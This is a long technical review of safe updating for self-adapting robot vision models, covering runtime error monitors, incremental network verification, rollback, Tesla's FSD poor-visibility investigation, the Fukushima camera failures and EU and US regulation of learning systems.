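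A runtime monitor checks the classifiers against a stored test set to catch forgetting. It can notify a user, start retraining or shut the system down. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot measure accuracy on live images, so it relies on trust scores, such as the classifier's confidence and how closely each new image resembles the training images.

They tested the system on small pictures of rotated handwritten digits. A classifier trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. They then gradually increased the rotation of the incoming digits while the system retrained itself. On what they call slowly changing data, retraining with fast replacement kept accuracy higher and extended the range of angles the system could handle. On quickly changing data, retraining made no significant difference.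 The rotation rates they give for the two cases overlap, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

The result fits the theory of gradual change described earlier. A ceiling collapse would be more like a sudden 90-degree rotation. Rotation is also an easier problem than dust, because a rotated digit is still completely visible. Goodman and colleagues averaged only three runs of each trial, and they left for later work any tests of the parts meant to predict and certify future performance.

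### Keeping one model running while another is repaired

If a robot takes its vision model offline to retrain it, the robot has to stop or drive without it. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, avoid this with SADeepDECS, a method that uses two identical components. One makes predictions while the other retrains, and they swap roles when the repair is finished.

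In a simulated test, a robot follows a route while another robot sometimes crosses its path. A neural network predicts whether the two will collide, and a controller decides whether to wait or move. The program regularly checks the network's accuracy on its latest 1,000 predictions. If accuracy is below 90%, or the robot has become too slow or too unsafe, the spare component trains a new network on data that include recent mistakes. The new network must score at least 80% on a test sample. The program then measures how often the new network makes each kind of error and calculates new controller settings to suit those error rates.

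Fan and Lin started with a network trained on a very narrow range of situations. They then ran about 150,000 steps with inputs either spread evenly over all situations or drifting from one to another. Safety here means the probability of completing a move without a collision.

| Inputs | Perception | Accuracy | Safety | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Repaired network | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
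| Spread evenly | Unrepaired network | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Spread evenly | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Drifting | Repaired network | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting | Unrepaired network | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Drifting | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

The unrepaired network was more accurate than random guessing but less safe, probably because of the kind of mistake it made. In an example from Fan and Lin, a network in unfamiliar conditions misses 92% of the coming collisions, while random guessing would miss about half. Guessing also makes the robot wait more often, which slows it down but prevents some crashes. An update gate for a person detector should count missed people separately from false alarms, because overall accuracy can rise even when the detector misses more people, which is the more dangerous error.

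The gate in SADeepDECS never compares the old and new networks on the same data, so a network scoring 81% on its test could replace one that had just scored 89% on recent predictions. The Navy's second condition would block this swap if new weights had to meet the same 90% standard as the current ones. The robot always has predictions, but during a repair they come from the network that has just failed its check. A real robot should probably slow down until the new network is ready.

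The results also depend on the simulation. The network's input was five numbers describing the other robot's position and motion, not an image. The monitor also had access to which predictions were wrong, but the rescue robot may never receive that information when it misses someone.

### Proving that a changed network still has a property

Engineers can sometimes replace a test with a proof. Formal verification shows that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The property usually has the form

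for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out

where f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. *MUC-G4* (2025) notes that most verification methods deal with fixed networks. Changing the weights invalidates the proof, and starting again from scratch can take a long time.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) reuse parts of the old proof, which gives each neuron a range that is certain to contain its value. After an update, the program checks one layer at a time. If inputs within each layer's old ranges always produce outputs within the next layer's old ranges, and the last layer's outputs are still acceptable, the property proved for the old network also holds for the updated one. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input between 0 and 5 by a weight of 2, and the old proof allowed it any value from 0 to 12. If an update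 raises the weight to 2.2, the output is at most 11, so the old range still works. At a weight of 2.5, the output could reach 12.5, and the program would have to repair the proof from that layer onwards.

The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. Its network turns each image into one number, which sets the horizontal position of the next point to drive towards, and the property being checked limits the range of that number. Across four updates, re-checking took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original time, with the separate checks running in parallel. But the proof covered only the layers after the convolutions, because existing tools couldn't handle the whole network. It left out the early layers that process the image itself, which are the first that dust affects.

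In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) repeat the verification while the network is in use. For a small network that predicts human movement, they reduced the time per check from 11.4 seconds to 0.12 when only the last layer changed. For an image classifier whose weights were changing, the time fell from 74.8 seconds to 7.8. A camera running at ten frames a second would record 78 frames during the 7.8-second check.

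The property checked for the classifier was that its answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 256. This proves that the answer is stable but doesn't prove that it is right. A collapsed detector that reports "nobody" for every image would also satisfy it. To prove correct recognition, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every dusty image that contains a person. They don't have one, which is why they train detectors on examples.

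Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights before the update and prove that performance on the old task will stay above a chosen limit within it. The guarantee has a small probability of error because they estimate performance from a finite sample. If an update falls outside the region, the program moves it back inside. In the simplest version, each weight has its own permitted interval. If that interval is 0.7 to 0.95 and training would set the weight to 1.1, the program sets it to 0.95. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that it could serve as evidence for regulators.

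This guarantee could replace the test for forgetting on clean images, and it would take no time from the operator. It cannot replace the test on dusty images, because it covers only the old task and an update that changes nothing satisfies it. The weights that work best in dust may also lie outside the permitted region, in which case the robot gives up some of the benefit of adapting in return for guaranteed performance on clean images.

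### Estimating errors without labels

Once the copy has control, the robot needs a way to notice if it gets worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a monitor for models that keep changing. It tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began:

running risk = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t)/t

R₁ is the error rate on the first batch of images of the version in use at that time, R₂ is the same for the second batch, and so on. The monitor raises an alarm when

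L > U + 0.05

L is a lower confidence bound on the running risk, U is an upper confidence bound on the source model's error rate on clean images, and 0.05 is the tolerance. With the bounds Schirmer and colleagues chose, the monitor has at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The robot has no labels in the field, so the monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a proxy for error. It flags an image if 1 minus the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Some flagged images will have correct answers, so the monitor subtracts the share of clean images that the source model flagged but got right:

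running risk ≥ share flagged in use − share flagged but right on clean images

Suppose the source model is wrong on 10% of clean images and flags another 7% that it gets right. If the updated model flags 42% of dusty images, the running risk is at least 42% minus 7%, or 35%. If the limited number of images adds an uncertainty of 4 percentage points to each estimate, L is 31% and U is 14%. The alarm sounds because L is above the threshold of 19%.

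The threshold has to change with the model. Tent, for example, lowers a model's uncertainty whether or not its answers improve, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer images. After every update, the program runs the new version on 1,000 labelled clean images and chooses the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. That is a lot of extra work for a robot's computer, but 100 images worked almost as well, with only a slight delay in one test.

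The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on photographs with the most severe noise, for every update method tested, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR. Each step used 32 images, so a robot processing ten frames a second would take 80 seconds to complete 25 steps. The monitor raised no alarm on clean photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance.

Schirmer and colleagues also caused a collapse on purpose by running Tent with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. The model soon gave every image the same answer, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards, even though a collapsed model can be completely confident. The labelled clean images probably explain why. A model that always gives the same one of 1,000 answers is wrong about almost all of these images, so the best threshold flags nearly every image. The rescue robot's labelled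 set needs plenty of images with people in them to keep this protection. If most were empty, a detector that always reported "nobody" would be right about most of them, and the alarm might not go off.

### Where the label-free alarm can fail

The limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about the proxy. The share of images that the model gets right but the monitor flags can be higher in use than on clean images, but only by as much as the share of errors that the monitor fails to flag. Schirmer and colleagues found that this held in nearly all their tests, but checking it required labels for the test images, and the robot has no such labels.

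Confident mistakes are a worse problem for a search. If the updated detector misses 40% of people and is confident each time, the monitor flags none of those images. The assumption still holds, but the bound on the running risk stays close to zero and no alarm sounds. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects every failure. The monitor would also miss errors like Grounding DINO's confident detections of the wrong object, described earlier.

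The method also assumes that images are independent of one another, which video frames aren't. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm may come too late where a late warning does much more harm than a false one, and a search for survivors is such a case. The running risk is an average, so a long clean stretch at the start would delay the alarm further. Restarting the average at each update avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If five restarts each had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 67%.

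The proxy must also suit the update method. With T3A and STAD, two methods that change only the network's last layer, uncertainty varied too little between images at first, and the alarm failed to sound even under severe noise. A different proxy, the distance between an image's internal features and the nearest typical example of a class, worked better. Engineers would have to find out which proxy suits their update method before the mission.

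A few true labels remove the need for the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to label most images and corrects the result with a small number of human labels. Suppose the second model disagrees with the detector on 20% of the unlabelled images. On the human-labelled images it disagrees on 10%, but the detector's true error is 25%. The estimated error is then 20% + (25% − 10%) = 35%. In a test with slowly increasing noise, the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. This monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only human labels raised it at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor never raised an alarm, but the model in that test was frozen, and they say their way of setting thresholds still needs work for models that don't change.

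Each step used one human label. At ten seconds a label, the 160 steps between the harm and the alarm would take the operator about 27 minutes, which is longer than the lens stays dusty.

### When the monitor adapts along with the model

A monitor can lose the signal it needs if it tracks only the model that is adapting. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in forecasting, where a program adjusts a frozen model's predictions of things like electricity use and weather. Unlike a robot's vision model, such a program eventually receives the right answers. After a lasting change in the data, a monitor tracking the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one tracking the adapted model's errors raised none. The adapted model had adjusted to the change so quickly that its errors no longer revealed it.

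Even then, the robot needs to detect that conditions have changed, so that someone can clean the lens and the robot can go back to the source model afterwards. This is another reason to keep the frozen source model running in the background.

Han and colleagues also show how overlapping data can invalidate a statistical guarantee. Each of their forecasts covers 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts predict 95 of the same values. In simulated data without any change, a test designed to raise a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs did so in 58 or 59. With independent data, it did so in two or three. In the simplest case, using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee. Successive frames from a slow robot overlap in a similar way, so a monitor should probably sample frames taken in different places, even though it will then react more slowly.

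False alarms matter because, in these experiments, an alarm made the adjusting program discard its estimates of how reliable its settings were, so it learned much faster from whatever data came next. When those data were bad, its predictions could become wildly wrong. This happened in 60 of 450 runs, compared with 1 of 450 when the researchers removed that reset and kept the rest of the response. Restoring the weights of a tested model is more cautious, because it doesn't depend on the data that caused the alarm. The frozen model also beat the adapted version in 29 of 30 comparisons when feedback was as slow as it would be in practice.

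Some researchers adapt the checker as well. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from camera images whether a small racing car will stay on its track. Their safety predictor became poorly calibrated in unfamiliar conditions, so they updated it by entropy minimisation, which needs no labels. In their tests, the updates kept accuracy high and reduced false positives. On the rescue robot, however, adapting both the checker and the detector to the same dusty images could lead them to learn the same mistake. At least one part of the check should stay fixed, such as the labelled held-out set or the source model.

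### What a rollback has to restore

Each saved version should include the weights, the normalisation statistics, the detection threshold and the monitor's threshold, because a threshold chosen for one version may flag far too many or too few images with another.

The robot also has to choose which version to restore. When the lens is wiped at minute 40, the source model is the obvious choice, and the robot can switch to it as soon as its dirt detector reports a clean lens instead of waiting for errors to build up. If an update goes wrong while the lens is still dusty, an earlier updated version that passed its tests may be better than the source model.

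Restoring the weights doesn't undo what the bad version did while it had control. If a collapsed detector found nothing in ten frames of a cell in the hazard map described earlier, the cell still looks searched after the rollback, and the robot has little reason to go back. Engineers can prevent this by recording which model version added each piece of evidence. Because the map stores totals, the program can subtract everything the bad version added. The estimate for the cell returns to its starting value of one half, and the room goes back on the list of places to search.

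## Failures in deployed machines: road vehicles, reactor robots and rescue robots

The checks and rollbacks described so far come from simulations, datasets and small test vehicles. The most detailed public record of cameras degrading while people depended on them is a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla's cars don't retrain themselves on the road, but they have a system meant to detect poor visibility. Tesla has updated that system, and the regulator is still investigating whether the update works.

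### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked a lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic. A Tesla Model Y then struck the Toyota and one of the people helping, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge the driver, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The Tesla was using the company's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), and glare had also caused the earlier collision, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

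While FSD drives the car, the driver is the fallback and has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In Arizona, low sun blinded the driver and may have degraded the cameras too, so FSD and its fallback may have failed together.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one in Arizona, and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, Malay Mail reports. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more incidents. The investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not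 they were known to have failed, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

When Tesla began switching its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes with late or missing alerts. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

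An alert one second before impact is too late to help a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 105 km/h a car covers 29 metres a second, so it travels 44 metres before that driver touches the brake.

NHTSA is mainly interested in conditions that the car can't overcome by itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, but neither helps with airborne dust or sun glare. The nine crashes therefore resemble the rescue robot's first minutes after the ceiling collapse, when dust fills the air, more than the long period when its lens is dirty.

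### An update that might have affected three of them

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

This is weak evidence that the update works. An earlier alert could count as an effect even if the driver still had no time to brake. The engineers may also have designed the update with some of these crashes in mind, and a fix usually looks best on the cases that prompted it. The nine crashes are not a random sample of all such crashes, because they are the ones NHTSA happened to learn about. Even if they were, three in nine would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 70%.

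A better test would compare the crash rates of cars with and without the update. In March 2026 NHTSA could not do this, because it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The result depends on how much of the fleet has the update. Suppose all cars drive equally far in poor visibility and ten more crash in those conditions, five with the update and five without. The updated cars' crash rate would be one ninth that of the others if 90% of the fleet had the update, the same if half had it, and nine times as high if only 10% had it.

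Updating the model in the field makes this problem worse. At one update a second, the rescue robot would run 1,200 versions of its detector during the 20 dusty minutes, and a second robot in the next room would run a different 1,200. After an accident, investigators could identify which version was running only if the robot had saved it. Methods like Tent change few weights, so for a 100-megabyte model, saving just the changed weights for all 1,200 versions would take about 1.2 gigabytes.

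### What the regulator asked for

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The list shows what an investigator needs to know about an update after something has gone wrong.

| What NHTSA requested | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| The software version in each crashed car, and whether it had two named updates | Whether crashes continue in updated cars |
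| Monthly mileage by driving mode | How many crashes to expect for the distance driven |
| The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the detector's training and test data | Whether the detector ever learned these conditions, and whether anyone tested it on them |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases | How often the detector fails, and in which direction |
| The time from an obstruction coming into view to its detection, and from detection to an alert | Whether the driver has time to act |
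| Changes made to reduce false braking, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms came at the cost of more missed hazards |
| Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term in its internal documents | How Tesla tracks changes in performance |

The request about false braking concerns a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. A company that gets complaints when its cars brake for nothing has a reason to make the detector less sensitive. The harm appears only later, in the rare cases where the detector should have triggered but didn't. The rescue robot's engineers would have the same reason to reduce sensitivity if its operator complained about constant false alarms.

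An update can also weaken a warning without changing the detector. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss a silent yellow message even when the detector is right, though a quieter alert might be sensible if drivers had learned to ignore the loud one.

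An earlier Tesla recall shows why an update needs checking after it is installed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles over Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and sent them an update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own tests, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. That recall addressed drivers' misuse of Autopilot, not poor visibility, so it is not evidence of how good the newer update is.

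### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with ordinary radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no suitable radar existed when Tesla stopped using radar. Electrek's editor replies that such radars have been available for years.

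Peynot and colleagues' dust experiments support part of each argument, because their radar was noisy even in clear air but hardly affected by dust. That noise is a real drawback, but it seems a poor reason to give up the one sensor that still works when the cameras fail.

NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek takes the title as a strong hint that Tesla knew radar would help, but the document is not public and its title is weak evidence of its contents.

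Tesla's other defence is that it has changed the cameras, but accounts of what it changed differ. Transport Topics reports that Tesla changed the cameras on older vehicles. MarketBeat interprets Musk's remark on an April 2026 earnings call to mean that Tesla had changed its cameras some months earlier and that the regulator's filings concern older vehicles. The second reading is more plausible, because Musk said on the same call that cars with an older computer would need new cameras as well as a new computer to get the current hardware, and that Tesla would have to set up small factories to do this efficiently (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). If most older cars still have their original cameras, they have received only software remedies.

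Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which vehicles had it. Even if it works perfectly against glare, it can't recover light that dust has blocked.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include the software versions in the crashed cars, the full list of changes to the system and the trade-offs of reducing false alarms. By 5 December 2026 there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or an end to the investigation. No court has decided the Arizona case, because Tesla settled with the woman's daughter on undisclosed terms.

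### Two dead cameras at Fukushima

In September 2024 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was trying to retrieve its first sample of melted fuel from the wrecked Unit 2 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The sample was to be less than 3 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes in three reactors. Operators controlled a telescopic arm from a room 400 metres away because of the radiation. Nuclear Engineering International reported that on 17 September, during a check before the arm was to grip any debris, images from two of its four cameras stopped arriving properly and TEPCO suspended the work.

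The two cameras were at the end of the arm, where the gripper is. TEPCO did not continue with the other two, which were further back. A robot with four cameras has little redundancy if only two of them have a close view of the task.

The engineers first inspected the cables, connectors and video converters. On 25 September they pulled the arm back into its enclosure and found no visible damage to the cameras. They left the power on from 27 to 30 September in case the cameras recovered in the enclosure's lower radiation, then switched them off and on again. The images still did not come through, according to TEPCO's *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024). On 17 and 18 October, a month after the failure, TEPCO replaced both cameras, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the new ones were sending images properly.

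The cause remained uncertain in these accounts. A government official suggested humidity, because the air in the vessel is like a sauna and water constantly cools the debris. TEPCO doubted this because the cameras and cables were waterproof, but agreed to investigate. It also tried to revive the cameras where radiation was lower, which suggests it suspected radiation too.

No model update could have helped, because a vision model can't learn from images that never arrive. An update could even have done harm. If a robot's camera failed and its software passed on a uniformly black image, the signals in the network's first layers would have a standard deviation close to zero. If the robot recomputed its normalisation statistics from those frames, it would divide by a number close to zero, and the first good image after a repair could produce enormous, meaningless outputs. A robot should check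 that its camera is still delivering new and varied images before it updates anything. This check takes little computing power and needs no neural network.

### Robots in mines, ruins and fires

The field reports from underground robots describe delays and errors in tracking position, not injuries. In the cases described earlier, drones lost track of their own motion in dust, and a vehicle steered around a wall that wasn't there. Better recognition of people would not have solved any of these problems. The robots needed to determine where they were and whether the space ahead was clear, and in each case part of the remedy was to use another sensor or reduce the dust the robots raised, rather than change the vision model.

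These reports are informative because engineering teams had a reason to publish what went wrong. They come from tests and competitions, where the teams expected trouble and could try again. A fire brigade has less reason to write a paper when its robot fails to see a hole and drives into it.

Firefighting robots in service are still mostly remote-controlled, like Colossus, the machine Paris firefighters used inside Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019. If the lens on such a robot gets dirty, the operator sees the picture deteriorate and decides what to do. No person detector steers the robot, so a bad update to one could not send it the wrong way. Reports of vision models failing in fires are scarce mostly because people rarely rely on the models there, so the scarcity doesn't mean that the models cope well with smoke.

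More autonomy would change this. An operator who watches one video feed will notice brown haze within seconds, but one who supervises four robots and looks only when one raises an alarm depends on each robot's monitor, much as the drivers in the nine crashes NHTSA identified depended on their cars' monitors. NHTSA suspects those drivers may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

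### What the records leave out

Nine crashes are too few to calculate how dangerous poor visibility is for a camera-based car, and the distance driven in such conditions is unknown. In April 2026 a Tesla executive said that customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD, according to Alvarez. That gives about one known crash per 1.1 billion miles, but almost all of that driving was presumably in good visibility. If 1% of it was in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one per 11 million miles, and if 0.01% was, one per 111,000 miles. NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

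The count of crashes is probably also too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, so some of the most serious crashes may be missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records leave the public with even less information.

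Rescue robots seem to have no public register of failures comparable even to this flawed record. None of the machines in these cases retrained itself. Tesla's engineers wrote the updates and sent them to the cars, people controlled TEPCO's arm, and the underground teams reported their dust problems as failures of sensing and navigation.

There appears to be no public report of anyone coming to harm because a robot updated its own vision model in the field. This is weak evidence that such updates are safe, because frozen models are still standard practice. Nobody has published the number of missions in which robots updated their models. By the calculation used earlier for tests without a miss, ten independent missions without harm would show only, with 95% confidence, that harm occurs in fewer than about 26% of missions. A hundred would lower the bound to about 3%.

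Harm of this kind would also be hard to recognise. When a car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, investigators have a crash to examine. If a rescue robot's updated detector misses a survivor, the operator assumes the room is empty and sends the robot on. Rescuers who find the body days later may have no reason to suspect the update. They could check whether it was at fault only if the robot had kept its images and a record of which model version processed them.

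## What safety rules say about models that change after approval

Safety approval usually covers one fixed version of a system. Assessors test that version and read its documentation, and the manufacturer then sells copies of it. If a robot changes its model's weights during a mission, it no longer runs the version that the assessors tested.

Nobody could repeat the tests after every update. The rescue robot could run 1,200 versions of its model during its 20 minutes in dust, and labelling 59 new images for each version would take an operator about 197 hours. A regulator can therefore either forbid learning in use or approve in advance how a model may change and within what limits.

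### Learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

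Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

A provider can only set limits on how a model may change, such as which weights may change, by how much, and how far performance may fall, because it can't list in advance the weights the model will learn in a dusty building. It is unclear how loose those limits can be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, illustrates the difficulty with software that ranks job applicants. Routine retraining on newer applications could change how well the software performs for different groups of people, and lowering the cut-off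 for a shortlist could change the risk without altering any code. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which affects how often they need another.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The rescue robot has two such loops. Its pseudo-labels become training data, and its detections help decide which rooms it records next.

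### Self-evolving behaviour in machinery law

The main EU law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). An EU document on the planned reform, published by the Austrian Parliament, raised two concerns about the older rules: software updates can change how a machine behaves after sale, and manufacturers may be unable to assess all the risks of a learning system before they sell it.

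The Regulation has a strict category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety component carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, a third party must assess components in this category. The same applies to a learning safety system built into a machine, but the third party then assesses only that system, not the whole robot.

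The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also models that did all their learning beforehand. A safety system that is updated in the field counts as self-evolving on either reading. A frozen person detector counts only on the broader one. On the narrower reading, it would fall into the less strict category that covers other protective devices that detect people, where a manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it follows the relevant official standards.

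The rules still allow a robot to learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine is intended to change. The manufacturer must also prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

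A log of uploaded safety software must cover the five years after each upload. Manufacturers must also enable the recording of safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for one year. The word "uploaded" fits an engineer installing new software better than a robot changing its own weights every second. A cautious interpretation would count each change as an upload and save every version.

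Machinery law defines a substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A bad vision update could make the robot more dangerous without requiring such devices or measures, so it might not count as a substantial modification.

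If a change does count, whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The exemption for non-professional users would not cover a fire brigade whose operator retrained the detector on site.

### Dates, and whether the rescue robot is covered

As of December 2026, the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

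| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for the uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in certain regulated products, and new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market earlier |

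The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The Machinery Regulation will contain the requirements for this AI instead, according to a UK government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The European Commission has to write these rules, and they must reflect the AI Act's provisions on feedback loops, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for planned learning. The Machinery Regulation already excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification, but it doesn't explain how a manufacturer can plan what a model will learn. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

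A fire brigade's ground robot would normally come under the Machinery Regulation. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists autonomous mobile robots among the technologies that the regulation is meant to cover better. The regulation excludes robots designed specially for the army or police and some machines for nuclear sites, and it largely excludes drones regulated by aviation law. A fire brigade that built its own robot would count as the manufacturer.

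Whether the rules on learning apply to the person detector depends on what the robot uses it for. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. If the detector keeps the 50 kg robot from driving into a casualty, it performs a safety function. A protective device must remain fully effective or give a stop command, so the law requires the robot to stop if dust on the lens makes the detector less effective.

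If the detector is only used to find survivors, it probably doesn't perform a safety function under machinery law, which mainly protects people from the machine itself. The most likely harm from a bad field update is that a survivor isn't found, and the law largely doesn't cover that.

The AI Act might cover the search directly. Its Annex III includes systems that set priorities for dispatching firefighters and other emergency services. A map that determines which room rescuers enter first is arguably such a system, although legislators probably had emergency call centres in mind.

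A high-risk system sold before the deadline stays outside the EU's AI Act until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls this a loophole. The exemption gives owners a reason to leave an old model unchanged even if it works badly in dust.

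### Aviation, medical devices and automated vehicles

Aviation guidance is the least open to models that learn in use. The 2024 guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers models that learn offline and are frozen when the regulator approves them, but not models that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year also separates "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

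Under EASA's guidance, developers define the conditions in which a model will operate and test it on data kept separate from the training data. They monitor it in service but retrain and test any new version before it is used in flight. For the rescue robot, this would mean saving the dusty images and retraining between missions. The detector would be better prepared for the next building but would not improve during the current mission.

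The US medical-device scheme lets a regulator approve changes before anyone makes them. Congress authorised it in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- **The modifications.** The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
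- **The protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it.
- **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. It must not release a version that fails the plan's tests. The plan can include automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

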